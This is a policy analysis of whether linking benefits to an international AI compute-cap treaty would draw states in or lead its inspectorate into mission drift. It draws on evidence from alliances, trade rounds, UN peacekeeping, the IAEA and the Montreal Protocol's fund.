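Pressure and reward are hard to tell apart here. If members may buy advanced chips and others may not, a government can describe its export licence as a benefit of joining or as the end of a penalty. Either way, the sponsors have given states a reason to join without adding provisions on development, labour or data to the treaty.

The claim that states will not join for safety alone is therefore too broad. It is most plausible for countries that have both something to lose and the leverage to bargain, such as hosts of large data centres, and also plausible for China, which is too powerful to coerce. But a treaty with a global fund and rules on bias could still lack the sanctions relief and chips that Chinese participants asked for in Shanghai.

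### What trade offers did for military alliances

The most direct test of whether linked benefits bring states into an agreement comes from European military alliances. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) compared successful negotiations, taken from a database of alliance treaties, with failed ones found in diplomatic histories. Earlier researchers had mostly studied signed treaties, and from those alone they could not tell whether an offer made signing more likely.

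The dataset covers 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European power. Of these, 181 produced an alliance and 127 did not. Linked offers sometimes failed. In 1816 Spain asked Britain for help against rebellions in its colonies but refused to open them to trade in return, as Britain wanted. In 1877 the British prime minister, Lord Beaconsfield, sought an alliance with Austria-Hungary against Russia and asked, "How much money do you want?", but he did not get the alliance.

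Governments may make offers mainly when a deal is already likely, so a simple comparison of success rates could mislead. Poast therefore used a method called matching, in which he paired each negotiation that included a trade offer with a similar one that did not, and compared how often each group reached agreement. He matched them on factors such as the size of the smallest army, the number of parties, whether the states bordered one another, whether a crisis was under way and how many of the governments were democratic.

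From 1860 to 1945, an offer of trade cooperation raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. Historians may not have recorded some offers made in negotiations that collapsed. When Poast allowed for this, the largest effect consistent with his assumptions fell to 23 points.

For the earlier period, 1815 to 1859, Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, found the opposite effect: a trade offer lowered the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points. He argues that European governments did not yet value free trade agreements much. These agreements became an accepted tool of diplomacy after Britain and France signed one in 1860. On this account, a linked benefit works only if the other side wants it, so offering every AI treaty partner the same package looks unwise.

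Both estimates rest on very few offers. Only 20 of the 308 negotiations included an economic offer, and only 12 of those concerned trade. Matching also cannot correct for differences that historians did not record, such as a private hint that the other side was ready to sign. Poast infers from the rarity of the offers that they are burdensome, because voters may dislike them and officials have to carry them out.

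Linked benefits may also help hold an agreement together. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast, 2013) examines buffer states, which lie between two recent or current enemies and often have trouble keeping allies. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded less often and suffered fewer opportunistic violations by their allies than buffer states in other alliances. Poast argues that linkage should therefore work in nearly any treaty. That claim extends far beyond buffer states, and governments may have added trade provisions mainly to alliances they already intended to honour.

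### What linkage did in farm trade talks

Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied whether linking farming to industry in negotiations helped the United States open farm markets in Japan and Europe between 1970 and 1999. An early version of the study covers 156 negotiations with Japan and 114 with Europe. Davis classified each result as no opening, minor opening or major opening, then estimated the effect of linkage, controlling for factors such as American threats, economic growth and domestic politics.

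The early version used a four-step scale of linkage. The strongest link required governments to accept or reject industry and farming together. Compared with talks on farming alone, it raised the probability of a major opening by about 70 percentage points in Japan and 41 in Europe.

Domestic lobbying explains much of this. Farmers in both places fought imports, while manufacturers usually stayed out of the argument. A package gave manufacturers something to lose if the farm talks failed. In 1991, Japan's exporters endorsed a draft trade deal that tied all the subjects together, and they urged their government to be flexible on farming. Japan later opened part of its rice market. In looser regional talks in 1998, each government could set its own pace. Business said little, and Japan refused even a small concession on fish.

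A formal ruling that Japan had broken trade law also raised the probability of a major opening, by 66 percentage points. That was almost as much as a strong link, even though such cases usually concerned a single policy. In Europe, a ruling had no clear effect. American threats of retaliation helped somewhat in Japan, mainly when the ruling party had a secure majority. They had no clear effect in Europe, which is a reason for caution about relying on sanctions to bring countries into an AI treaty.

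Davis counted each farm product as a separate case. Her reported percentages imply that a single trade round accounts for about 21 of the Japanese cases and 26 of the European ones. That round provides much of the evidence on strong links, so anything else unusual about it could inflate the estimates. Her study measures how much governments conceded once they were negotiating. Because the Japanese and Europeans already belonged to the trade system, it is only indirect evidence about attracting new members.

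*Levels of Linkage*, a study of 70 European Union agreements, found that governments reached consensus by trading concessions within an agreement, while trades across separate agreements did not explain it. This suggests that a linked concession has to be in the same agreement. When governments vote on two agreements at different times, one of them can get what it wants in the first and then oppose the second. A farm minister also has little reason to accept a loss so that another ministry can gain. One negotiator described promises of future support as "a currency which is easily devalued."

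The issues that EU governments traded were usually parts of the same subject. In one negotiation on refugees, they were the length of protection, the distribution of refugees among countries and the rule for ending the scheme. Governments negotiating a compute treaty could similarly trade over the level of the cap, the frequency of inspections and the division of costs, all of which already belong in a narrow treaty. The EU trades are therefore weak evidence that sponsors should put a development chapter in the text instead of promising a separate treaty later.

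### Why one trade package concluded and another stalled

Many of Davis's cases come from the Uruguay Round, the package deal that created the World Trade Organization. The previous round, which ended in 1979, produced ten agreements from which governments could choose, and did little to open farm markets. In 1990, Latin American delegations walked out of a Uruguay Round meeting in Brussels because the offers on farming were too weak. Governments concluded the round in 1994 with larger farm concessions than in any previous trade negotiation.

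The package had a threat behind it. The United States and the European Community left the old trade agreement after joining the new organisation, so a country that refused the package would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets.

Governments tried the same approach in the Doha Round, launched in 2001. The talks broke down in 2008, largely because the United States and India could not agree on how far developing countries could raise tariffs to protect their farmers. By 2015 ministers no longer agreed on whether to continue the round. A government that rejected the Doha package kept all its existing rights, so it had much less to lose by refusing than governments had in 1994.

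One part of the Doha agenda led to its own agreement, which ministers adopted in June 2022. It bans subsidies for illegal fishing and for fishing overexploited stocks. It took effect in September 2025, after two-thirds of the members had accepted it. To finish it, negotiators left out broader rules on subsidies that help countries build too many boats. The agreement lapses after four years unless members add such rules or decide to keep it without them. It was not completely separate from other subjects, because ministers also loosened patent rules for COVID-19 vaccines at the same meeting.

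These negotiations fit the idea that packages succeed when states stand to lose a lot by refusing them, but too much else changed between the negotiations to prove it. By 2008 the organisation had more members, and China, India and Brazil had much more power to refuse. For a compute treaty, the comparison suggests that the effect of bundling may depend on what a state would lose by staying out. A state that would lose access to chips is in a similar position to a holdout in 1994, but if a state would lose nothing, adding subjects may only give it more to object to.

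### Whether deeper treaties attract fewer members

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) argue that a single powerful AI institution would probably have to choose between strict rules and a large membership. Their main example is the Paris Agreement on climate change. Negotiators expected the US Senate to reject a treaty with binding targets, so they let each country set its own targets, which allowed the president to join without a Senate vote. This weakened the agreement for every other party, and the United States has since left it twice.

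Cihon and colleagues support this with cases rather than statistics, and some of their own figures complicate it. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the Uruguay Round, 125 parties agreed on deeper cuts of 38%, and the main drawback of the larger negotiation was that it took 91 months.

Adding subjects can also reduce membership. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, show that linking a public good, such as a stable climate, to another issue may lead more countries to cooperate on the public good but fewer on the other issue. They cite a model by the economist Alberto Alesina and colleagues in which coalitions face a trade-off between how many countries they include and how many policies they cover.

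A treaty's depth also varies by member. A compute cap would be deep for the United States and China and shallow for Barbados, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention is deepest for countries that had a stockpile to destroy.

Some subjects that sponsors might add would change this. A capacity fund requires little of the countries that receive it. But a rule that a person must review every dismissal recommended by AI would bind employers in every member state, including those that gave up almost nothing under the cap. The treaty would then require more of the states that would otherwise be easiest to persuade to sign.

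Cihon and colleagues report that other researchers have proposed dividing military AI into several treaties instead of one, so that powerful states can ratify at least some of them. Separate treaties would let a state accept a compute cap without labour rules. Because a state could also accept a capacity fund without the cap, separate treaties suit sponsors who do not need the fund to attract members.

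### How far alliances and farm trade resemble AI

Alliances are a fairly close comparison in one respect, since governments in Poast's data traded economic benefits for security commitments when their survival could be at stake. But an alliance protects only its members, usually against a common enemy, while a compute cap has to bind rivals and also protects states that stay out. The alliance talks also involved at most five states. They provide some evidence that the United States could win over a particular host state by offering a benefit that state values, but very little that a standard package would attract 150 governments.

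Davis's findings depend on companies that wanted the package enough to argue for it at home. In a host state, universities and cloud companies might lobby for a treaty that gave them chips. In the United States, chipmakers might welcome sales to new members, but frontier developers would face limits on their own training. No large American industry would obviously gain from the cap itself, the way Japanese exporters gained from open markets.

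Trade negotiators can also tolerate failure, because countries can go on trading under the old rules, as they did after the Doha talks collapsed. Cihon and colleagues expect negotiations over new technology to be slow when a few states have much more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments. Both conditions hold for AI. Finke puts American developers' lead at about seven months, and the Uruguay Round lasted thirteen times as long.

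## Whether bundling leads to mission drift

Critics who expect a bundled AI treaty to lose its purpose rely on four premises. First, the concessions that win members become functions of the new body. Second, those functions acquire staff, budgets and supporters who want to keep them. Third, the functions take money and attention away from preventing a catastrophe. Fourth, nobody with enough power stops this. For bundling to guarantee mission drift, all four would have to hold every time.

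The premise about concessions is doubtful, because many demands end up in a preamble or as a vague duty to cooperate. The other premises concern what happens once a body has the extra work. UN peacekeeping and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are useful tests of these, because each has combined several jobs for decades.

### Doing more and doing the core task worse

Suppose a compute inspectorate starts with $100 million a year, all of it for inspections, and 200 data centres to monitor. The table shows three hypothetical versions of it ten years later.

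| | Inspections | Other work | Inspections' share of budget | Data centres | Inspection money per data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100m | $0 | 100% | 200 | $500,000 |
| Growth | $130m | $170m | 43% | 200 | $650,000 |
| Displacement | $70m | $30m | 70% | 200 | $350,000 |
| Overload | $100m | $0 | 100% | 400 | $250,000 |

The body whose mandate grew spends the smallest share of its budget on inspections but inspects best, while the worst inspector is the overloaded body, which never took on another task. A falling budget share is therefore weak evidence of harm unless funding for the core task also falls relative to its workload.

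Staff numbers need the same care, because a body might keep all its inspectors but fill its senior posts with people who made their careers in development. The number of inspections is more informative when compared with the number planned and with how quickly inspectors reach a suspicious site. Votes may matter most and are hardest to interpret. If members put off accusing a government of cheating because they need its support for the capacity fund, the core task has suffered even though the budget looks healthy.

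### Peacekeeping mandates

The UN Security Council writes the mandate of most peacekeeping missions and usually renews it every year. The Council described the two main tasks of the mission sent to Cyprus in 1964 in one paragraph. Oksamytna and Lundgren (2021) point out in *Decorating the “Christmas Tree”* that the mandate of a recent mission in the Central African Republic runs to fourteen pages.

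*Introducing the Peacekeeping Mandates (PEMA) Dataset* (Di Salvatore, Lundgren and colleagues, 2022) codes 365 resolutions on 27 African missions between 1991 and 2017, using a list of 41 kinds of task. The five oldest missions started with an average of 5.8 tasks, and the five that the Council set up in the 2010s started with an average of 20.8. Some of the increase comes from dividing old tasks more finely, as when "security sector reform" became separate instructions on the police and the army. But the early missions had no tasks in reconciliation or economic development, which later became common.

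Council members tend to add issues they favour, sometimes regardless of whether those issues matter in the country concerned, according to Security Council Report's *May 2016 Monthly Forecast* (2016). UN departments and campaign groups also lobby for their own language. Adding a task costs a member little because all UN members share the expense, and the government drafting the resolution usually wants a unanimous vote. This bargaining is looser than a state refusing to sign a treaty without a development fund, but it resembles what could happen at the regular meetings of a compute treaty's members.

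Secretary-General António Guterres complained about the practice on 28 March 2018. According to the verbatim record, UN Security Council's *8218th meeting* (2018), he asked the Council to stop writing mandates that looked like Christmas trees, and said the mission in South Sudan "cannot possibly implement 209 mandated tasks". He must have been counting individual instructions, so his figure is not comparable with the averages above. He also thought that attempting too much diluted the UN's efforts, but he gave no example of a core task that had suffered.

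In the same speech, Guterres complained that peacekeepers in Mali lacked nearly 100 armoured personnel carriers and that arbitrary budget cuts were undermining missions. Those shortages would also have hurt a mission with only ten tasks.

Robert Blair, Jessica Di Salvatore and Hannah Smidt provide better evidence of dilution. They compared mandates with records of what missions in Africa did between 1998 and 2016, and found that missions with more fragmented mandates carried out less of what the Council had asked, especially in peacebuilding. The added work seems to have suffered more than the security work, which is not quite what critics of bundling would predict.

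Broad mandates can also serve the original purpose. Di Salvatore and her co-authors cite research in which peacekeeping missions that combined security with elections, justice and reconstruction prevented a return to war better than those that only monitored a ceasefire. The Council does not assign mandates at random, so the breadth may not have caused the better results. But helping to run an election can clearly be part of ending a war, whereas subsidising a university's chips is not part of counting training runs.

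### What followed the complaint about South Sudan

Guterres used the speech to launch a reform called Action for Peacekeeping. By the end of 2018, 151 countries had endorsed a declaration of shared commitments, according to Security Council Report's *Is Christmas Really Over?* (2019). The Council was slower to change its own practices. Côte d'Ivoire and the Netherlands drafted a resolution on how to write mandates, but some permanent members were reluctant to accept collective rules, and the draft went on hold.

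By early 2019, eight of the 17 mission mandates that the Council regularly renewed included some ranking of tasks. In Mali, for example, peacekeepers were to carry out secondary tasks only if these did not interfere with the priorities. Critics replied that a ranked mandate was still a Christmas tree if it kept nearly all the tasks.

The Council has also removed tasks. It ended the South Sudan mission's capacity-building work in May 2014, after the government became a party to a civil war, because helping the government might look like taking its side. A few months earlier, the Council had strengthened the mission's mandate to protect civilians, according to the UN document on ReliefWeb that records both decisions. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the mission's mandate expanded through most of the 2000s and began to shrink in 2016.

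A larger change in South Sudan came on 30 April 2026. The Council adopted an American draft by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining, and US ambassador Mike Waltz said the aim was to get the force "back to basics" (Associated Press, 2026). The resolution prioritises protecting civilians and supporting aid delivery, and keeps human rights monitoring. The Radio Community's *UN renews UNMISS mandate as South Sudan seeks role change* reports that Britain, France, Greece and Latvia supported a narrower mandate, while China and Russia warned that the changes could weaken the mission when the country was already insecure.

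That warning deserves some weight, because the same resolution cut the troop ceiling from 17,000 to 12,500, and soldiers do much of the work of protecting civilians. A shorter list of tasks may help the mission focus, but civilians will not necessarily be safer with fewer troops.

So members can push back, though in this case it took eight years from Guterres's speech and a determined government with the right to draft the text. UN panels had already asked for achievable mandates in 2000 and 2015. In his latest review, from July 2026, the Secretary-General again calls for "focused and adaptable mandates", in the words of UNMAS's *5 Facts about the future of UN peace operations*. These repeated calls support the critics' belief that extra tasks are hard to remove. Removing them from an AI inspectorate could be harder still, because most peacekeeping mandates expire unless the Council renews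 them, while a function in a founding treaty usually lasts until governments agree to amend it.

### Who makes a mandate grow

Economists and political scientists often describe an international secretariat as an agent that works for governments, its principals. The governments cannot watch everything it does, and its officials may want more posts and a bigger budget than the governments would choose. On this account, extra functions appeal to the staff whether or not they help the core task. Governments guard against this by controlling the money, requiring reports and choosing senior officials.

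Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore put more emphasis on what officials believe. In *Rules for the World* (2004), they argue that bureaucracies gain authority from expertise and from their power to classify problems. The International Monetary Fund, one of their cases, began by lending to countries with temporary shortages of foreign currency. When its programmes failed to fix these shortages, its economists concluded that they had to change more of the borrower's economy, including taxes, subsidies and public companies. The economists could sincerely believe that each addition served the original purpose.

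Officials can also resist expansion. Oksamytna and Lundgren point to Barnett and Finnemore's finding that secretariats often have cautious cultures and distrust rapid change. A UN official who expects to take the blame when a mission fails has good reason to want a mandate the mission can carry out.

Oksamytna and Lundgren tested these expectations on 19 peacekeeping missions launched between 1998 and 2014 by comparing the tasks the UN Secretariat recommended with those the Council adopted. The Council kept 89% of the recommended tasks. It added tasks of its own about as often as it dropped the Secretariat's, and it was more likely to reject a task that had never appeared in an earlier mandate. Of the governments that drafted resolutions, the United States was the most likely to drop tasks.

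The high rate of agreement does not show who persuaded whom, because the Secretariat may recommend what it expects the Council to accept. But the Council's own additions are hard to attribute to ambitious officials. If sponsors of a compute treaty worried only about the inspectorate's staff, they would overlook governments that wanted to use the inspectorate for other purposes.

A mandate can also include a function that never gets the staff critics assume it will. Security Council Report describes how Russia and China allowed language on human rights and the protection of women in mandates, then led efforts in the UN's budget committee to cut the posts for that work. Whatever their motives, the separate budget vote stopped some of the added tasks from growing.

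Budgets limit work on the core task in the same way. The Congo mission's budget for 2018–2019 was $38.8 million less than the Secretary-General had requested. The mission's head, Leila Zerrougui, told the Council that the money was shrinking while the mandate stayed the same.

### The atomic energy agency's two tasks

The IAEA grew out of President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Its statute, which took effect in 1957, directs it to spread the benefits of nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes. Inspection therefore began largely as a condition of assistance, and it became a much bigger job after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. That treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material and promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology.

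Inspections, which the agency calls safeguards, took roughly a tenth of its regular budget in 1970 and about a third by the mid-1980s. By the early 2020s they took nearly two-fifths, or about €150 million a year, while the agency's technical cooperation fund, which pays for work in areas such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and power planning, had an annual target of about €90 million in voluntary contributions. Inspection's share of the budget therefore grew, the opposite of what proponents of the drift argument would expect. An official from 1957 who saw promotion as the agency's main purpose could, however, complain that inspection had displaced it.

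The two tasks still affect each other's funding. Developing countries have long wanted assistance to grow along with inspections. Members held the regular budget nearly flat in real terms from the mid-1980s until 2003. When they agreed to increase it, mostly for safeguards, the package also raised the target for technical cooperation. The agency obtained additional inspections, although bundling made this harder.

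The agency's most serious failure came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site the agency regularly inspected. Its inspectors had mainly checked the material governments declared, in the buildings governments showed them. This weakness arose because governments had designed the system to limit what inspectors could see, not because the agency spent money on farming and medicine.

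The agency then strengthened its inspections. In 1992 its board confirmed that it could demand a special inspection of an undeclared site. Inspectors began to take environmental samples, such as swabs from walls and machines, which can reveal traces of enriched uranium that a government has not reported. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can sign to give inspectors more information and wider access. More than 140 countries have brought it into force.

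The agency made these changes without giving up technical cooperation. Davenport (2022), in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*, notes that its work ranges from nuclear accidents to food and public health, but that people now associate it most closely with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

Roberts is more critical. In *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, he argues that conflicting goals within the agency sometimes slow its adoption of new inspection tools. The agency has to assist, inspect and improve safety, and he finds it unclear which should take priority. He also reports that, among the cases of cheating he considers, the agency detected only North Korea's. A body that only did inspections might have adopted environmental sampling sooner, but it might also have had fewer places to inspect, because many of the governments that accepted the agency's inspections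 also wanted its assistance.

### Whether technical help aided weapons programmes

Mission drift would waste some of an inspectorate's effort. It would be worse if the inspectorate's aid programme created the danger that its inspectors are looking for. Researchers have studied this possibility in the nuclear case.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which earlier research on nuclear assistance had overlooked. Using the agency's project records, they found that help related to the nuclear fuel cycle was a statistically significant factor in states' decisions to seek nuclear weapons after 1972. The fuel cycle covers mining uranium, turning it into fuel and dealing with the spent fuel. Some of the skills involved are much more useful for making a bomb than those used to treat cancer with radiation.

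Matthew Fuhrmann had reached a similar conclusion in 2009 about direct help between countries. He collected more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that states receiving this help were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they faced a security threat.

One objection is that governments already thinking about a bomb have more reason to ask for help with uranium. Controlling for a country's wealth or its enemies can reduce this problem, but researchers cannot observe a leader's private plans. Few governments have begun weapons programmes since 1972, so a handful of cases can also strongly affect the results.

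Hymans (2011) argues that civil cooperation may often hamper weapons programmes in developing countries. His main case is Tito's Yugoslavia, where foreign training and contacts gave scientists more opportunities to leave for careers abroad. A state that loses its best physicists will find it harder to build a bomb, even if foreign programmes helped to train many of them. The case shows that technical help does not always increase a state's capacity, but one country is not enough to establish that such help usually hampers weapons programmes.

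In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller looks at nuclear power programmes in general. He accepts that they bring technical skills but argues that other effects offset this. A civil programme attracts outside attention, so a secret weapons effort beside it is easier to notice, and a country that relies on foreign fuel has more to lose from sanctions. He credits much of this to governments that worried about proliferation from the beginning and acted to prevent it.

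The IAEA's members have restricted assistance when they became suspicious. In 2006 the board declined to support safety work on Iran's heavy-water reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium. The following year it cut or froze 22 of the agency's 55 projects in Iran. But in 2009 the US Government Accountability Office found that the agency's assistance programme had given more than $55 million over eleven years to Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the US government then considered sponsors of terrorism. The sum alone does not show that any of the help reached a weapons programme.

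An AI treaty that shared its benefits would face the same problem. Giving hospitals a diagnostic model is more like the agency's medical projects, while supplying a large cluster of chips is more like its fuel-cycle work. At the rate used earlier, 320 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. A programme that gave ten universities 32 chips each would distribute enough for one such run, though someone would have to bring the chips together or coordinate the distant clusters.

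Miller's reassuring result may not apply well to AI. Turning a civil nuclear programme into a weapons programme takes years and special buildings, which gives other governments time to react, but a computing cluster can switch from crop research to a forbidden training run as soon as someone loads different software. On the other hand, a developer with thousands of chips gains little from a few dozen more, so the states already closest to dangerous systems would gain least from such help.

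### From catastrophic risk to everyday AI

Some opponents of international AI governance fear that a safety body would end up controlling how ordinary people and companies use AI. Barnett and Finnemore's account of the International Monetary Fund suggests how this might happen without anyone planning it. Suppose a model well below the compute cap helps criminals attack a power grid. The inspectorate's staff could reasonably conclude that limits on training are not enough and ask to see how developers test their models. After the next incident, they might ask who uses the models and for what.

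Bundling would make mission drift easier. An inspectorate that already checked hospital software for bias, or companies' automated dismissals, would have staff, legal powers and local contacts in areas far outside frontier training. Governments could then give it a new duty without creating a new body.

But the reach of a treaty that covers only computing power could widen too. If algorithms kept improving at the rate assumed earlier, a cap that starts at 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 10²² in a little over six years to block the same systems. Sixteen H100s could complete a run of that size in about 18 days. The inspectorate would then have to monitor universities and medium-sized companies, even though its job hadn't changed.

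Institutions can influence subjects they do not govern. Cihon and colleagues describe how environmental treaty negotiators avoided trade measures because they feared conflict with World Trade Organization rules. A powerful AI body might similarly discourage governments from writing their own rules on AI in schools or hospitals. Cihon and colleagues also warn that a central body gives companies a single place to lobby, which could help the industry capture its regulator.

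The IAEA's history is somewhat reassuring about mission drift. After almost seventy years, the agency still cannot tell a government whether to build a nuclear power station, and its safety standards are mostly advisory, even though the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 gave governments a strong reason to make them binding. Countries wanted to make their own decisions about energy supply. They would probably be just as protective of decisions about software that their businesses and armed forces use every day.

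### Paralysis

Disagreements over linked issues can stop a body from doing its original job as well as from taking on new areas. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members, works by consensus and has not produced a treaty since it negotiated the nuclear test ban in 1996. For years China and Russia wanted talks on weapons in space alongside talks on banning the production of material for nuclear bombs. The United States wanted the ban but not the talks on space, and linking the two kept both negotiations from starting.

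A single member can disable an institution that it accuses of exceeding its mandate. The United States accused the judges on the World Trade Organization's highest court of doing so and blocked the appointment of new ones. As a result, the court has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

Peacekeeping has run into similar limits. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *A New Vision for Peace Operations* (2024) reports that missions have closed in recent years because they lost the support of the host government or the Security Council. Mali demanded in 2023 that the UN mission there leave, and the last peacekeepers withdrew by the end of that year. The UN had 14 peacekeeping missions at the end of 2018 and 11 in 2025. The Institute for Security Studies' *UN peace operations review may struggle to deliver for Africa* describes a chronic funding crisis. These closures suggest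 that international bodies cannot expand at will, since these missions would probably have been among the hardest to close if they could.

An AI treaty with a capacity fund would give its members more ways to block one another. States that relied on the fund could refuse to approve the inspection budget until richer members paid their share. The frontier states could withhold payments until the inspectorate dropped an investigation. A consensus rule would protect each side from a mandate it had not agreed to, but it would also let any member stop the others from tightening the cap as algorithms improved.

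A paralysed inspectorate could block better efforts. Cihon and colleagues warn that an ineffective central institution may do this because governments can point to it as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

### Whether drift is guaranteed

The IAEA's record shows that bundling does not always cause mission drift, but the agency had an unusual advantage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave powerful governments a strong interest in inspections, and they were willing to pay for them.

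Peacekeeping better supports the weaker claim that a list of tasks tends to grow when several governments can each add to it and share the cost with everybody else, and that shortening it can take years. The same could easily happen in an AI body whose members met often and wanted different things from it. It would be less likely if the frontier states paid most of the budget, since they would notice the cost of every addition.

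Neither institution had to correct its mistakes quickly. The IAEA had been operating for 34 years when the scale of Iraq's programme became clear, and its members took another six years to agree on the Additional Protocol. An AI inspectorate could drift for a much shorter time, recover completely, and still miss the training run it was set up to stop.

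## Ways to pay for participation without widening the mandate

Sponsors who need a reluctant government's consent can pay for it without giving the inspectorate another job. They can set up a separate fund, sign a second treaty, leave other subjects to later protocols, or define the inspectorate's functions so narrowly that a concession cannot become one of them. These designs fail in different ways, but under all of them the money may stop once the government has consented.

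### How a fund brought China and India into the ozone treaty

The best-known separate fund belongs to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its first version required rich countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used few CFCs got ten extra years.

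China and India still refused to join. They used only a few per cent of the world's CFCs, but both expected hundreds of millions of households to buy refrigerators, and that growth could have cancelled much of the reduction elsewhere. Their governments argued that rich countries had done nearly all the damage and that chemical companies in those countries would now profit from selling the substitutes. They wanted money and access to the new technology before they accepted a limit.

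At a meeting in London in June 1990, governments agreed to give the Montreal Protocol's new Multilateral Fund $160 million for its first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The United States had opposed the fund until shortly before the meeting, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate change. It obtained a clause stating that the arrangement did not prejudge other environmental issues.

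No AI negotiation has produced evidence this direct. China and India refused a burdensome limit, the halving of CFCs, then accepted a full phase-out after the sponsors offered what they had asked for at the London meeting. But trade restrictions, as well as money, gave them a reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990, and China and India risked losing export markets if they stayed out.

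### Paying only for the cost of compliance

The fund pays what the treaty calls "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $1 million of new machinery to stop using CFCs, and the machinery saves it $200,000 in running costs. The fund would pay $800,000. The owner would have to pay for any enlargement of the production line.

This rule gives governments a reason to build polluting factories and then ask for money to convert them. The fund's board therefore refused to pay for converting any capacity that companies installed after July 1995. It did pay countries to close existing plants, and in 1999 it approved $150 million for China to shut down its CFC production over about ten years.

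The board has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can control the money alone. The fund has its own secretariat in Montreal, while the treaty's secretariat is in Nairobi. The World Bank and three UN agencies carry out most of the projects. A separate committee reviews compliance, so the officials who approve a grant do not also have to accuse the recipient of violating the treaty.

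Developing countries had almost entirely stopped using CFCs by 2010. But in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of these gases had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund had paid to end production. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Payment had not prevented the cheating. Researchers caught it because the gas showed up in air samples thousands of kilometres away, and a secret AI training run would leave no such trace.

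### How the ozone treaty widened

Many companies replaced CFCs and similar chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing HFCs under the ozone treaty in 2009. India objected for years, arguing that HFCs belonged in the climate talks. At Kigali in October 2016, governments agreed to cut HFCs by 80 to 85% over about three decades and to let the fund pay developing countries' extra costs. India and several Gulf states got a later timetable than most other developing countries.

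The fund's budget rose from $540 million for 2021–2023 to $965 million for 2024–2026, partly because of this new work. The fund can now also pay for some improvements in appliances' energy efficiency, which has little to do with ozone.

The Kigali Amendment supports the worry that a successful fund attracts new tasks and drifts from its mission. But the new task had a substantive link to the old one, since the treaty had encouraged the use of HFCs. Governments also made the change openly over seven years, and it binds only the states that ratify it. By then the fund had finished most of its work on CFCs, so the new task did not displace that work.

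### What a similar fund could buy for a compute cap

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give owners 120 days to move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored facilities. Countries would also have to update a register of these chips every 90 days. A fund could measure and cover the net cost of these tasks. If a university's bill for housing its chips rose by $200,000 a year but it saved $50,000 on electricity, the fund would pay $150,000. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar within countries, where governments could buy owners' chips or subsidise their electricity in return for moving the chips.

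A fund on this model would suit host states, which bear costs from inspection. It would be harder to compensate them for investment they might have attracted without the cap, because nobody can observe that investment and hosts have a reason to exaggerate it.

The model fits most other developing countries poorly. A government with no advanced chips has almost no compliance costs, so it would receive almost nothing. The ozone fund reduced this problem by paying for small national offices in well over a hundred countries, many of which used only small amounts of the chemicals. An AI fund could likewise pay for customs officers who can recognise smuggled chips and staff who can test models. That would meet the part of the G77's demand that supports the cap, but not its requests for university computing or technology transfer.

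If the sponsors want to pay for those as well, the fund's spending would no longer have a natural limit. The board would have to decide how much computing power each country deserves, a question without an obvious answer. A separate board would at least keep the inspectors out of that argument.

### Parallel treaties and framework conventions

Governments could also sign a compute treaty and a development treaty on the same day. Scher and colleagues expect something like this. They put everything into one draft for illustration, but think different agreements would cover its parts. They point out that governments created the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the later limits on American and Soviet missiles separately.

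Parallel treaties keep the two mandates apart, but a parliament can ratify one and reject the other, so a government could accept subsidised computing power without ever accepting the cap. The sponsors can prevent this by opening the development treaty only to members of the compute treaty. This one-way link avoids some of the danger of a two-way link because members could end the benefit without having to end the cap. However, it doesn't protect a recipient whose rich partners ratify the cap but never contribute to the fund.

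A framework convention spreads the bargain over time. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, define it as a treaty that sets broad duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. The convention usually creates a secretariat and a regular conference of its members, and most protocols are open only to those members. For AI, the convention could set general duties on both safety and benefit-sharing and leave the cap and the fund to separate protocols, so that states could join one without the other.

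The main danger is delay. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The Montreal Protocol took effect within months of its parent ozone convention, so a long delay isn't inevitable. But a government that accepted the cap because it expected a benefits protocol could wait a decade for that protocol. If the benefits protocol came first, a government that wanted the cap could wait just as long.

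Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid convention, with detailed rules where governments already agree and a list of protocols they must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates. A deadline that makes governments meet still cannot make them agree, and delegates who missed it would probably set another.

### Fixing the functions and the term

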